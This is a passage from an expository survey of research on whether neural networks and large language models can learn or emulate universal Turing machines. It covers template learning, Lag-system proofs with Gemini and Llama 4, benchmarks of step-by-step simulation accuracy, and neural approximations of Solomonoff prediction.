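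The method represents an algorithm as a set of templates. It divides a string of bits into small blocks, and each template specifies which output bits to set to 1 if a block contains a certain pattern. An output bit is 1 if any matching template sets it and 0 otherwise. The output then becomes the next input.

To add two binary numbers *p* and *q*, we need four templates for each bit position. If the two bits are 0 and 1, or 1 and 0, the new bit of *p* is 1. If both are 1, the carry bit is 1. If the carry bit is 1, the next bit of *q* becomes 1, except that the last carry stays where it is. The sum of 1 and 3, or 01 and 11 in binary, takes three steps:

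| | Carries | *p* | *q* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 00 | 01 | 11 |
| After step 1 | 01 | 10 | 00 |
| After step 2 | 00 | 10 | 10 |
| After step 3 | 10 | 00 | 00 |

The answer consists of the leftmost carry followed by *p*, which gives 100, or 4.

The training set contains each template once, on its own. Two 10-bit numbers have ten positions with four examples each, so 40 examples are enough for all 4^10 (more than a million) possible pairs. Each additional bit adds four examples but multiplies the number of possible pairs by four. The training set can grow this slowly because each rule involves only one block, and the network applies many rules at once.

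### Why the templates do not interfere

Back de Luca and colleagues use the theory of the neural tangent kernel to show that a network trained on single templates responds predictably when several match at once. The kernel measures how similar two inputs are for the purposes of training. For an infinitely wide network, the theory gives an exact formula for the average result of gradient descent. In this formula, the prediction for a new input is a weighted sum of the training answers, and the weights depend on the kernel.

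The researchers encode the templates so that their inputs are at right angles to each other. Every template that matches the new input then gets the same positive weight, *w*₁, and every other template gets the same weight *w*₀, which is zero or slightly negative. If an output bit should be 1, exactly one matching template sets it. If *u* other templates would also set it, the prediction is

*w*₁ + *u* × *w*₀

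which is positive as long as *u* is less than −*w*₁/*w*₀. For addition this ratio is at least 4, while *u* is at most 1. If the bit should be 0, no matching template sets it and the prediction is zero or negative. Rounding positive values to 1 and the rest to 0 therefore always gives the correct bit.

This describes the average over random starting weights, and a single trained network may differ from it. The method therefore trains many networks separately, averages their outputs and rounds the average after every step so that small errors don't build up. For addition and multiplication, the number of networks needed grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, but only with the logarithm of the number of steps. With enough networks, the probability that the ensemble is right at every step on every possible input can be as close to 1 as we like.

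### A one-instruction computer

The same proof covers a computer whose only instruction is "subtract and branch if negative". This is the instruction from Giannou and colleagues' looped transformer, except that it does not jump when the result is zero. With unlimited memory, this computer is Turing-complete.

The instructions and the memory are both part of the network's input, so a user can run a new program without retraining it. By the paper's formula, a computer with 256 eight-bit memory slots and room for 64 instructions takes 46,651 templates, plus some extra examples that never match anything. Its memory can be in more than 10^616 different states.

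This is exact learning of a universal machine's rules, except that its memory is fixed. Adding memory makes the input longer, so the networks must train again. *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* (Fetrat Qharabagh, Back de Luca and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by using the same trained networks at every node of a graph, where each node exchanges messages with its neighbours. If each node has a limited number of neighbours and a limited memory, the amount of training data doesn't depend on the number of nodes. A Turing machine's tape would fit this design, with one node for each square and the state stored at the node where the head is. A longer tape would need more nodes but no new rules. The number of networks in the ensemble would still have to grow, but only with the logarithm of the tape's length and the number of steps.

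There is much less evidence from networks of realistic size. Back de Luca and colleagues confirmed the formula's predictions numerically for addition, multiplication and rearranging bits, on numbers of up to ten bits. They trained actual networks, with 50,000 hidden units each, to rearrange bits. The proof also depends on the researchers' careful choices. In the one-instruction computer, for instance, they made data pass through a chain of blocks one at a time, because copying it directly would have made too many templates set the same bit.

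### Five single-purpose machines

*Transformers are Bayesian Networks* (Coppola, 2026) reports training small transformers, with about 4,000 weights, to predict single steps of five Turing machines. One machine adds 1 to a binary number, and the others subtract 1, flip every bit, shift the bits left, and shift them right. All five transformers reached 100% accuracy on validation data after four passes through the training data.

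This is weaker evidence than a universal machine would provide, because each transformer learned the table of a machine that does only one job. A sixth job would require training another transformer, while Xu and colleagues' model only needs a new program in its input.

A network of this kind could probably learn the 15-state universal table too, but, as with the DN, that would show only that training can store a small table when the data contain every entry. Coppola also concludes that gradient descent finds the weights constructed in the paper's proof, but perfect accuracy doesn't establish this, because many different sets of weights could give the same predictions.

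### What was learned and what people supplied

In each of these cases, a working interpreter already existed. The MicroPy interpreter produced the training steps for Xu and colleagues, Back de Luca and colleagues wrote the templates by hand, and Coppola's transformers learned from the steps of machines with known tables. Like Turing with his P-type machine, the researchers transferred a design they already had.

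The transfer was still harder for the MicroPy transformer than for a DN. A lookup table would be useless to it, because it hardly ever receives exactly the same text twice. It had to learn, without any guidance on where to look, which parts of a text of up to 4,096 tokens matter for the next step, and to ignore the names and values that don't. The experiment shows that ordinary training can find weights that work, at least for programs of moderate size.

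People also supplied the outer loops. PENCIL's loop deletes finished work and returns the remaining text to the transformer, and Back de Luca and colleagues' loop rounds the network's outputs and feeds them back in. Each loop is the same for every program and never chooses the next step, so the network still does the computing. But a network that makes one prediction at a time could not run a program without this repetition.

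Gradient descent is not by itself evidence of learning. *Universality of Gradient Descent Neural Network Training* (Welper, 2020) constructs networks in which each step of gradient descent carries out one step of a chosen Turing machine. The construction builds the machine's table into the network from the start, through the shape of the function that training minimises, so training runs the machine without having learned it. By contrast, the MicroPy transformer started from random weights, and it would have learned a different interpreter from traces of a different language.

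The training data came from a program that already did the whole job, faster and without errors. An experiment without such a program would have to give the network less information. Cai and colleagues hoped to train networks that invent recursive methods. Back de Luca and colleagues leave open whether exact learning is possible when a network must work out the basic instructions from incomplete traces.

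## Are large language models already universal machines?

Xu and colleagues had to train their transformer to execute programs, but in 2024 Schuurmans and colleagues proved that an existing language model trained on ordinary text, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, can act as a universal machine if it is given the right prompt and an outer program stores the data and keeps calling the model. A later paper reached the same conclusion about small networks with random weights, so this kind of universality is a very poor measure of how capable a model is.

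### Reading from the front, writing at the end

A language model normally reads the most recent part of a text and adds a token to the end. If the text outgrows the context window, the model no longer receives the beginning. Schuurmans and colleagues instead start the window at the beginning of the text. The model still adds its output to the end, and the window then moves forward by one symbol, so the model eventually reads every symbol, including those it wrote, however long the text becomes.

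A Lag system works the same way. The logician Hao Wang introduced Lag systems in 1963 as a variation on Post's tag systems. Each rule gives an output for one sequence of *N* symbols. At each step, the system finds the rule for the first *N* symbols of its string, adds the output to the end and deletes the first symbol. A 2-tag system looks at only one symbol and deletes two. A language model that has a window of *N* tokens and always gives the same output for the same input is a Lag system with one rule for each possible window.

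Wang proved that Lag systems can simulate any Turing machine. Schuurmans and colleagues found a more direct translation in which the system reads only two symbols at a time. The string represents the tape as a ring, with # marking the end, and the symbol under the head also records the machine's state. For example, the Lag system takes eight iterations to reproduce the sorting machine's second move, which changes `B1AA` to `2BBA`. The arrow marks a state that must move to the symbol on its left.

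| Iteration | First two symbols | Added at the end | String afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | B, 1A | B | `1A A # B` |
| 2 | 1A, A | 2B← | `A # B 2B←` |
| 3 | A, # | A | `# B 2B← A` |
| 4 | #, B | # | `B 2B← A #` |
| 5 | B, 2B← | 2B | `2B← A # 2B` |
| 6 | 2B←, A | B | `A # 2B B` |
| 7 | A, # | A | `# 2B B A` |
| 8 | #, 2B | # | `2B B A #` |

Iteration 2 applies the sorting machine's rule `1ABL2`, and iterations 5 and 6 transfer the state to the B on the left. The other five iterations only move a symbol from the front to the back.

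### Why moving right takes so long

The symbol added at each iteration depends on the first symbol and the one to its right, so information can only pass to the left. To move the head one square to the right, the system has to send a signal left almost all the way around the ring and make it stop in the correct place.

Schuurmans and colleagues do this with two signals, which they compare to the hands of a clock. The fast signal travels around the ring, and the slow one moves one place each time the fast one completes a circuit. The slow signal stops when it reaches the square just to the right of the head. The rule for the head's square, which depends on its right-hand neighbour, then sends a third signal around the ring. When the third signal reaches the square where the slow one stopped, the head moves to that square.

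If the string has *n* symbols, including the end marker, a left move takes 2*n* iterations. A right move takes

*n*(*n* − 1)² + 3*n*

iterations. For the four symbols above, that is 8 for a left move and 48 for a right move. For 100 symbols, it is 200 and 980,400.

When the head reaches the end marker, the system needs more tape, so it adds two symbols, a blank and a new end marker. Only the rules for this case make the string longer. Without them the system would have a fixed amount of memory and would not be universal. The language model must therefore be able to answer with one symbol or two. It ends each answer with a special token, which the outer program discards.

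### Putting the rules in a prompt

Schuurmans and colleagues applied this translation to the 15-state universal machine. The resulting Lag system has 262 symbols, each of which combines a tape symbol, a state and a signal, though the state and signal may be blank. It has 2,027 rules, 16 of which add two symbols. The researchers represented each symbol as a pair of tokens to make it easier for the model to handle.

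Their system prompt, the fixed text that comes before every input, contains copies of the entire rule list. At each iteration, the outer program puts the next two symbols after this prompt, and Gemini must return the matching rule's output. After some experimentation, they found a prompt with which Gemini gave the right output for all 2,027 rules. This rule-by-rule check proves that the system is universal, just as it would for a conventional program. The model's input never gets longer during a computation, so Qiao and colleagues' results about long inputs don't apply.

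Google later retired Gemini 1.5 Pro, so outsiders could no longer check the result. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, 2026) therefore repeats the proof with Llama 4, whose weights anyone can download. The new proof uses a Lag system with 1,857 rules and 249 symbols. An automated search revised the prompt by trial and error, using the rules the model got wrong as feedback. With the final prompt, Llama 4 executes every rule correctly.

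Neither paper reports running a program this way, and it would be extremely slow. The 15-state machine can need 3,200 squares to encode a single state letter of the system it simulates. With a string of that length, one move to the right would take about 33 billion calls to the language model, or more than ten years at a hundred calls per second.

### Networks with random weights

In 2024 Schuurmans and colleagues also conjectured that nearly every language model is already universal when its weights are still random, and that training only makes its behaviour understandable to people. They called this conjecture "admittedly extreme".

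Lewandowski and colleagues tested this on small networks whose random weights never changed. A random network cannot follow written instructions, so they trained a codebook that represents each of the 249 symbols as a list of numbers. The frozen network received the lists for two symbols and produced a new list, which a program rounded to the nearest codebook entry. Gradient descent adjusted the two networks that translate between symbols and lists until the frozen network gave the right answer for all 1,857 rules.

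They tried this with three designs:

- an attention network with eight heads
- a recurrent network
- a "meta network", which adjusts a small inner network by gradient descent as it reads each input, then resets it

Each design had to reach a certain size before the method worked. With 64 numbers per symbol, it worked for all 30 random initialisations of every design, and some designs needed fewer numbers per symbol. The researchers allowed up to 20,000 training updates, but some runs succeeded after about 1,000.

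Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that training does not make a language model universal. In their view, training makes the model easier to program, because users can instruct a trained model in English, while a random network needs a specially constructed code.

### What does the model contribute?

A lookup table could replace Llama 4 in this proof. An *n*-gram model is a table that predicts each token from the *n* − 1 tokens before it. Schuurmans and colleagues prove that a 4-gram model with the same outer loop can simulate any Turing machine. The 1,857 rules, written out as a table, are therefore as universal as Llama 4. The table could simulate Llama 4 itself if someone wrote Llama 4's weights on the string, along with a program for using them. So universality can't be why Llama 4 is more useful than the table.

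Another objection is that the loop and the string are outside the model. In 2023, Schuurmans published a proof in which a language model used an external memory. The 2024 paper describes that result as weaker because parsers outside the model did some of the computation. In the newer proofs, the outer program only moves the window and adds the model's output to the string. Lewandowski and colleagues reply that their procedure is the same as ordinary text generation whenever the text fits in the context window.

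This reply is only partly convincing. The proof gives the model two symbols from the front of the string, while in ordinary use it would receive the whole string. But the model still does the computing, because the loop never selects a symbol. As in Qiao and colleagues' agent, the model acts as the transition table, and only the model, the loop and the string together form a universal machine.

The codebook is a bigger problem for the claim about random networks. Lewandowski and colleagues stress that it gives every symbol its own code and that the network stays frozen. A fixed code for each symbol also can't carry out a long computation in advance, unlike the disputed encodings for Wolfram's machine.

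But the codebook is large enough to store the rules. Specifying the outputs of the 1,857 rules takes about 15,000 bits, and the codebook contains 15,936 numbers, 64 for each of 249 symbols. Its training data also included every rule. Training on a different set of rules would probably have produced a different codebook, which would have made the same random network behave as a different machine. Unlike an ordinary encoding, which translates programs for a machine that is already universal, this codebook helps determine which machine the network is. The universal machine's rules therefore still came from training the codebook, even though the network's own weights were not trained.

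Llama 4's prompt also contains the rules, but Llama 4 had already learned in training to find a rule in a written list and apply it. If it could do this reliably with any list, it would resemble Turing's universal machine more directly, because users could change the machine it simulates by changing the text. The proof covers only one list, with a prompt adjusted for that list.

### Randomness and failed prompts

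The proofs also assume that the model always gives the same output for the same input. Lewandowski and colleagues ensure this by always taking the highest-scoring token, a setting called temperature zero, and by fixing all random seeds. Chatbots often choose tokens partly at random. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) points out that these choices come from a deterministic number generator, so the whole system is still a deterministic Turing machine. That is correct, but the proof would still fail because the output would also depend on the generator's state, and the model could apply a rule correctly during the check and wrongly later. Temperature zero avoids this problem if the hardware and software repeat every calculation exactly.

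Lewandowski and colleagues also use their result to answer researchers who argue that language models can't plan or reason. A universal machine can run any algorithm, so in their view a failure shows only that nobody has found the right prompt. This is true in principle, but the same argument could be used to dismiss the lookup table's failure to plan. The right prompt might have to contain the entire planning algorithm, and running it might take billions of calls. Lewandowski and colleagues accept that computational complexity limits what people can get a model to do in practice.

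Training also seems to add more than "programmability". A trained model can translate a letter for a user who doesn't know how to write a translation program. Its weights contain useful methods and a convenient way to request them, both of which a random network lacks.

### How long can a model follow an algorithm?

In ordinary use, a language model follows an algorithm by writing out the steps, and a single mistake can spoil everything after it. If the model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets *t* steps right with probability *p*^*t*. Its chance of an error-free run falls to one half after about

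ln(1/2) / ln *p*

steps. This is 69 steps at 99% accuracy, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this formula to argue that small improvements on short tasks can greatly increase the length of the tasks a model can complete.

Wu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Reasoning of Large Language Models*, tested models on 100 randomly generated 2-tag systems with five symbols. The prompt gave the rules and one example, and the model had to write the string after each step, for up to 30 steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model, made no mistakes on 94 of the 100 systems. That is about 99.8% accuracy per step, which would give it an even chance of completing roughly 340 steps without a mistake. In ten longer runs, its first mistake came anywhere from step 16 to step 683.

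Gemini did equally well whether the symbols were letters, numerals or punctuation marks. Its accuracy was stable when the system deleted up to nine symbols at each step, declined with more deletions, and was close to zero beyond 15.

Wu and colleagues' results don't establish their claim that such failures are inevitable because the model generates text one token at a time. Llama 4 also generates its answers one token at a time in Lewandowski and colleagues' proof, but it never makes a mistake there because it has only 1,857 possible inputs and handles all of them correctly. The risk comes from new and longer inputs that arise as the computation continues.

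### Simulating Turing machines directly

*An Experiment on the Simulation of Deterministic Turing Machines by Large Language Models* (Lima, Slaviero and Haeusler, 2026) tested four models on 116 random Turing machines with two to eight states. The machines started with 8 to 64 symbols on their tapes and halted after 8 to 128 moves. The prompt explained how to carry out a move in seven steps, such as finding the current state and looking up the rule. After every move, a program checked the tape and ended the run if it contained an error.

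The share of runs without an error fell sharply after 20 moves for all four models. Gemini 2.5 Pro again did best, but fewer than a quarter of its runs were still correct from move 60 onwards. The paper describes this as predicting a correct move only about 25% of the time, which greatly understates the model's accuracy per move. If a quarter of runs have no error after 60 moves, the average accuracy is about 97.7% per move. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 completed any runs of 128 moves.

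The researchers left most settings at their defaults, which may have disadvantaged some models. When the models received the full history of the run, Gemini wrote an average of about 37,000 tokens per run, and the two GPT models wrote about 6,000. Gemini's runs lasted longer, which explains some of this difference, but Gemini may also have written out more intermediate steps. Its 116 runs with full history cost $199, or $1.71 per run of at most 128 simulated moves.

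### Learning from one's own mistakes, in the wrong way

Sinha and colleagues wanted to separate carrying out a plan from devising one. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers between −99 and 99 to common words. The model then received a series of words and had to keep a running total of their numbers. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first word, but when it had to answer without intermediate working, fewer than half of its runs were still correct after 15 words.

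The accuracy of individual steps also fell during a run, so the simple formula was too optimistic. To find out why, the researchers replaced some of the model's earlier answers with wrong ones. Even very large models made more mistakes later when more of their earlier answers were wrong, possibly because training on text teaches a model to continue a pattern, including a pattern of mistakes. Qwen3 models that reasoned at length before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

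Deleting the history also helped models without this kind of reasoning. Lima and colleagues, however, found that their models did better with the full history than with only the current tape. The results may be compatible, because Lima and colleagues ended every run at the first error. The history therefore contained only correct moves, which could serve as worked examples.

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many words a model could process in a single response while getting the total right at least 80% of the time.

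| Model | Steps |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

Without writing out intermediate steps, even large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not manage more than six. The figures in the table probably overstate how well the models would run an arbitrary program, because a model can add numbers in any order or in separate groups, whereas each move of a Turing machine depends on the one before.

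Developers have since released stronger models than any in these three studies, so the results apply to the models tested and don't establish a limit for language models in general. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, still lists as open questions whether reliability on such tasks improves with scale at all, and how much of a system's success comes from the model rather than the software around it.

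### Training on execution traces

Training can also include practice at running programs. In *CWM* (Code World Model), Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team (2025) trained a language model with 32 billion weights on ordinary text and code, and on step-by-step traces of more than 120 million Python functions. The traces came from running the functions in the Python interpreter, which recorded the values of each function's variables before and after each line.

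*Debugging code world models* (2026) illustrates the format with a function that adds 1 to its input. When the program calls the function with 3, the trace records that x is 3. After the addition line, it records that y is 4 and marks x as unchanged, then records that the function returns 4. CWM learns to predict both the next line that will run and the resulting values. Like the MicroPy transformer, it learns from an interpreter that already works.

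CWM reached 94.3% on a test of predicting what short Python functions return. To measure how much the traces helped, the team trained smaller models, with 8 billion weights, on different mixtures of data. Adding traces raised their score on the same test from 44.6% to 73.9%. But it had no real effect on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software (18.6% without traces, 18.4% with them). When the team also added three million records of AI agents trying to repair software, the bug-fixing score rose to 22.1%.

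### Running a program and writing one

A language model can sort a million names by writing a short program for an ordinary computer to run, instead of making the comparisons itself. The computer is already universal for practical purposes, so the model only has to supply a correct program, however many steps it takes to run. The model can also test the program on a few examples and correct its mistakes.

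The CWM team tested the full model in this way on SWE-bench Verified, where it could edit files and run commands on an ordinary computer. It fixed 53.9% of the bugs with one attempt at each, and 65.8% when it wrote 16 candidate fixes per bug and chose among them using tests, including some it had written itself. Even with 99.99% accuracy per step, a model that tried to run such software in its own text would probably make a mistake within 7,000 steps, which a processor completes in a tiny fraction of a second.

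A model's error rate in simulating a Turing machine is therefore a poor measure of what it can do with a computer. The lookup table is universal but contains no method for writing programs.

Running code inside a model can still be useful. The CWM team suggests that a model could trace a program that an ordinary computer can't run in its current form, or skip to a later line without working through every step before it.

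## What is learned when the steps are hidden?

CWM's training data included the value of every variable because the Python interpreter recorded it. Someone watching an ordinary computer sees only what appears on the screen, and must predict what comes next by guessing which program is running. In 1964 the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff described an ideal way to make such guesses. Neural networks can only approximate it. Even a network that predicts a computer's output well may be unable to do the computer's work.

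### Solomonoff prediction

Solomonoff's method considers every program for a universal machine and keeps those whose output matches the data so far. A program of ℓ bits gets the weight 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves its weight. The probability of a string *x* is the total weight of the programs that fit it:

M(x) = the sum of 2^−ℓ(p) over all programs p whose output begins with x

A series of coin flips spells out a particular program of ℓ bits with probability 2^−ℓ, so M(*x*) is the probability that a universal machine fed random bits will print output that begins with *x*. (The sum counts only the bits the machine has read by the time it has printed *x*, so the weights of competing programs never add up to more than 1.) Bloem (2025), in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, explains the idea with two monkeys. One has to type Shakespeare's works on a typewriter by chance,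 while the other, at a computer, only has to type a program that prints them, which is shorter than the works themselves.

Suppose the data so far are 0101 and only three programs fit.

| Program | Length | Weight | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3 bits | 8/64 | 0101010101… |
| B | 5 bits | 2/64 | 0101111111… |
| C | 6 bits | 1/64 | 0101000000… |

Programs A and C print 0 next, and B prints 1. The probability of a 0 is therefore 9/11, or about 82%. If a 0 appears, it rules out B. A then prints 1 and C prints 0, so the probability of a 1 is 8/9. A learner that picked only the shortest program would have ignored B and C from the start.

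The method makes few mistakes on any sequence that a short program can produce. Suppose a program of *N* bits produces the sequence, and the predictor always chooses the likelier symbol. Each mistake eliminates the programs that predicted the wrong symbol, which held at least half the remaining weight. The total weight starts at no more than 1 and can't fall below 2^−*N*, the weight of the true program, so the predictor makes at most *N* mistakes, however long the sequence is. A similar theorem covers sources that involve chance.

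### Why the ideal is uncomputable

*Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) lists three obstacles to computing M(*x*): there are infinitely many programs, some of them run forever, and outputs can be endless. The second is the most serious. Because of the halting problem, there is no general method for determining whether a program that has printed 010 and is still running will ever print the 1 that would add its weight to the sum for 0101. We can approach M(*x*) from below by running more programs for longer, but we never know how much weight is still missing.

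A computable substitute can't keep the guarantee. Given any computable predictor, we can write a program that runs it on the sequence so far and then prints whichever symbol it rates less likely. The predictor is wrong every time, while Solomonoff's method would make only finitely many mistakes on the same sequence. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites Tom Sterkenburg's stronger conclusion from 2018 that no computable approximation can have any of the method's optimality properties. Gold's limits on inference apply to computable learners, so Solomonoff's method escapes them because it isn't computable.

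A trained neural network is a computable predictor, so it can at best resemble the ideal predictor on the kinds of sequences it is likely to be given.

### Training on the outputs of random programs

Although nobody can compute M, it is easy to sample from a version of it with limits on program length and running time, by running random programs and recording what they print. Grau-Moya and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained networks to predict such outputs one symbol at a time. With unlimited capacity and perfect training, a network would minimise its average error by matching Solomonoff's predictions within those limits, without anyone calculating the programs' weights. The network's own weights are fixed after training, so it has to infer from the symbols it has read what kind of program is producing them.

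The researchers' universal machine, BrainPhoque, has seven instructions, which move along a tape, add or subtract 1, begin or end a loop, and print a symbol. Each random program ran for up to 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells and could print up to 256 symbols. The researchers trained simple recurrent networks, LSTMs, recurrent networks with an added stack or tape, and transformers. Each design came in three sizes, and each network trained on 64 million sequences.

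Larger networks generally predicted better. Grau-Moya and colleagues calculated an upper bound on the ideal predictor's loss from the length of each generating program, after removing useless instructions. Every network had a lower loss than this bound without seeing the programs. But they describe the bound as loose, so this result doesn't show how close the networks came to the ideal.

The networks could be compared with the best possible predictions for a simpler kind of data, in which the probability of each bit depends on a varying number of the bits before it. An efficient algorithm computes those predictions exactly. The largest transformer matched them, and the largest LSTM came close.

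The transformers' success did not extend to longer sequences. When the researchers tested the networks on 1,024 symbols, four times the training length, the transformers' predictions became much worse just after symbol 256. LSTMs performed best on the longer sequences. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026), a later review by the same group, suggests that unfamiliar position encodings probably caused the transformers' decline.

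The team also tested whether networks trained only on random programs could handle 15 other tasks, such as reversing a string, adding binary numbers and sorting. The transformers became slightly more accurate. This is weak evidence for a universal strategy, because simple rules of thumb help with many kinds of data. Bloem's example is that a character common at the start of a string will probably be common at the end.

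The training data also contained little hidden computation. Only about one sampled program in 5,000 produced an output without a regular pattern. A program that printed all 256 symbols within 1,000 steps ran fewer than four instructions per symbol, so an observer had little computation to reconstruct. The researchers later changed how they sampled instructions, which raised the share of outputs without a regular pattern from 0.02% to 2.5%. They proved that this kind of change preserves universality in the limit, but had not retrained their networks on the new data when they published.

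### Random networks and real data

Bloem replaced the random programs with neural networks with random weights, passed strings of random characters through several of these networks in turn, and trained a transformer on the results. This processing adds structure that a model can learn to recognise, though it adds no information. Bloem proves that, with a suitable choice of recurrent networks, repeating the process approaches the universal distribution in the limit.

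The trained transformer predicted all six test datasets better than chance without any training on them. It sometimes beat a Markov model that counts which characters follow which in the text so far, and its predictions improved with scale. The experiments included natural language and computer code. Models trained first on random data also learned faster and generalised better when Bloem then trained them on real data. On some datasets, though, the transformer did worse than the Markov model, even where Bloem had designed the data so that a better method exists.

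Genewein and colleagues argue that large language models move towards universal prediction in a similar way, because human text comes from so many different processes. Part of their evidence is that a good predictor can compress data by using short codes for likely symbols. Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights trained only on text, compressed images to 48.0% of their original size, while the image format PNG managed 61.7%. (If the model's own size counts, the result is about 140 times as large as the original data.)

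*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) objects that good compression doesn't show that a model weights programs by 2^−ℓ, because a compressor can favour statistically simple strings without evaluating programs at all. This objection is sound, and Genewein and colleagues say the gap between networks and the ideal is still large. But Chinchilla's results show that its predictive methods are useful well beyond text.

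### A small average error can hide a large one

Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, calculate what happens when a network comes close to the ideal without reaching it. Suppose its expected loss over a whole sequence is at most *η* bits above the ideal, and a particular source has weight *w* in the training mixture. The network's total squared error on that source is then at most a constant multiple of

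log₂(1/*w*) + *η*/*w*

The first term is the ideal predictor's share, and the second can be enormous when *w* is small.

For example, a program of about 20 bits might produce output whose opening occurs in one training sequence in 2^20, or about a million. A network could match the ideal predictor everywhere else but treat the 10,000 symbols after this opening as coin flips. Each of these guesses adds at most one bit of loss, so the average loss rises by less than 0.01 bits per sequence. The ideal predictor makes at most about 20 mistakes on this program's output, while the network makes about 5,000.

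The weighted average of the extra squared error across sources is at most about 0.7 × *η*, so a benchmark that samples typical programs would barely detect the problem. The problem is serious for a machine meant to be universal, because long and unusual programs are rare in the training data. Li and Teng show that giving a rare family of sources a larger share of the training data improves the guarantee for that family. They leave open what can be guaranteed for sequences longer than those in training.

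### Video models trained on computer screens

In *Neural Computers*, Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained video models on recordings of real computers, aiming for a single network that does the work of a computer's processor, memory and display. At each step, the network combines its previous internal state with the current picture and the user's input into a new state, then generates the next picture from it. The network never receives the contents of the recorded computer's memory.

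One set of models learned from recordings of command lines, where users type instructions as text. The data included about 1,100 hours of public recordings and some 128,000 shorter ones that the researchers scripted. A model generated a clip of about five seconds from a written description and the first frame. Other models learned to simulate a desktop from earlier frames and a log of mouse and keyboard actions.

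The command-line models produced readable text, scrolling windows and plausible colours. On the scripted data, this training raised the share of correct characters from 3% to 54% and the share of exactly matching lines from 1% to 31%. On the desktop, cursor accuracy rose from 8.7% when the model received just the cursor's coordinates to 98.7% when the researchers also supplied pictures of the cursor in the right positions. About 110 hours of purposeful activity by an AI agent gave better results than either of two much larger sets of random clicking and typing.

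The command-line model correctly answered only 4% of 100 arithmetic problems. Google's Veo 3.1 scored 2%. OpenAI's Sora 2 scored 71%, perhaps because a language model worked out the answers before Sora drew them.

With more detailed prompts, the command-line model's score rose from 4% to 83%. A more detailed prompt can include the correct answer, as about half of the arithmetic descriptions in the model's training data did. The improvement therefore shows that the model can draw an answer it has been given, and Zhuge and colleagues don't count it as evidence that the model can calculate.

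They set four conditions for what they call a Completely Neural Computer:

1. It is Turing-complete, which for a single network requires memory that can grow.
2. It is universally programmable, so that for any Turing machine some input installs that machine in the network's memory.
3. Its behaviour stays the same unless someone deliberately reprograms it.
4. It has advantages of its own over conventional computers, such as accepting examples or ordinary language as programs.

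None of the prototypes fully meets these conditions. Zhuge and colleagues write that "stable reuse and general-purpose execution remain out of reach". The tests replayed recorded inputs, and nobody used the models as live computers, so there is little evidence about whether an installed program would still work the next day.

### Predicting a universal machine and being one

A universal machine has to reproduce a program's output exactly, while a predictor divides probability among the programs that might have produced the output so far. If a command line shows `37 * 48` and a video model draws 1746 underneath instead of 1776, the calculation is wrong, but the prediction still scores very well on most measures of picture quality because only one character differs.

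The ideal predictor would not have this weakness. Suppose it reads a long series of random programs for the 15-state universal machine, each followed by its output after at most a million steps. A fairly short program can generate this series because the machine's table is small. Solomonoff's theorem therefore limits the predictor's total expected error, and after enough examples it would almost always predict a new program's output correctly, which would in effect require running the program.

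A real network makes a fixed number of calculations for each symbol, while a program may run for millions of steps before printing the next one. Unless the network can write out intermediate steps, it needs a shortcut. Genewein and colleagues describe a chess experiment in which such shortcuts worked well. A transformer with 270 million weights learned to predict how the chess program Stockfish would rate positions, without seeing its search through possible moves. The transformer solved 95.4% of a set of chess puzzles, compared with 99.8% for Stockfish at 50 milliseconds per move. The transformer learned much of what the search achieves, but it could not run a different program that someone gave it.

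In *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, Achille and Soatto (2026) prove that a different goal does require a universal machine. Their universal solver is given a problem and a way to check answers. It must find a correct answer to every such problem, taking at most a constant factor longer than the best specialised method. One such problem is to find the output of a given Turing machine on a given input, so a solver that always succeeds must be able to compute whatever any Turing machine computes.

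Achille and Soatto conclude that a model trained on a sufficiently general set of tasks must learn to simulate a universal machine. Their theorem supports this only if training succeeds on every possible task, which no finite set of tests can establish. The theorem describes what a perfect solver must be able to do but gives no method for training one.

Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, tried to make training favour simple programs. They proved that a transformer can hold an interpreter in its weights and a program in a series of learned prompt tokens. They designed a training objective that adds the length of the model's description to the length of the data when encoded using the model. On an algorithmic task, this objective favoured a hand-built solution that generalised well, but standard training methods failed to find such a solution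 when starting from random weights.

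## Does a human brain learn to act as a universal machine?

Anyone who has learned to read a transition table can follow any program with pencil and paper. In his 1948 report Turing wrote that a person with paper, pencil and rubber, under strict discipline, is "in effect a universal machine". Without the paper, the brain can keep track of only a few symbols at a time. It is much harder to tell whether people learn to be universal or are born with the capacity, because the neural models used to study the question all have part of that capacity built in.

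### The person and the paper

Turing's 1936 machine was a simplified model of a person calculating. He assumed a person can take in only a limited number of symbols at a glance, which is why people compare long numbers figure by figure. He also assumed the person has a finite number of "states of mind", because if there were infinitely many, some would be too alike to tell apart. A person who needs more states can write more on paper instead.

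In his 1936 paper, Turing also imagined a person calculating by hand who does one step and then leaves "a note of instructions" for the next step. For the sorting machine, the note might read "state 2, third square". A different person could pick it up the next morning, do one step and write another note, so no brain has to remember anything from one step to the next. Each step requires only a single lookup in the table from the brain doing it.

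This makes universality with paper fairly easy to achieve. The 15-state universal machine's table has only 30 cells. If the state were also written on the paper, an animal that could mark squares, move along a row of them and learn thirty responses would in principle be universal too. But its trainer would have to encode every program as long rows of `cb`. People are far easier to program, because they can read an unfamiliar table in a convenient notation and start following it at once.

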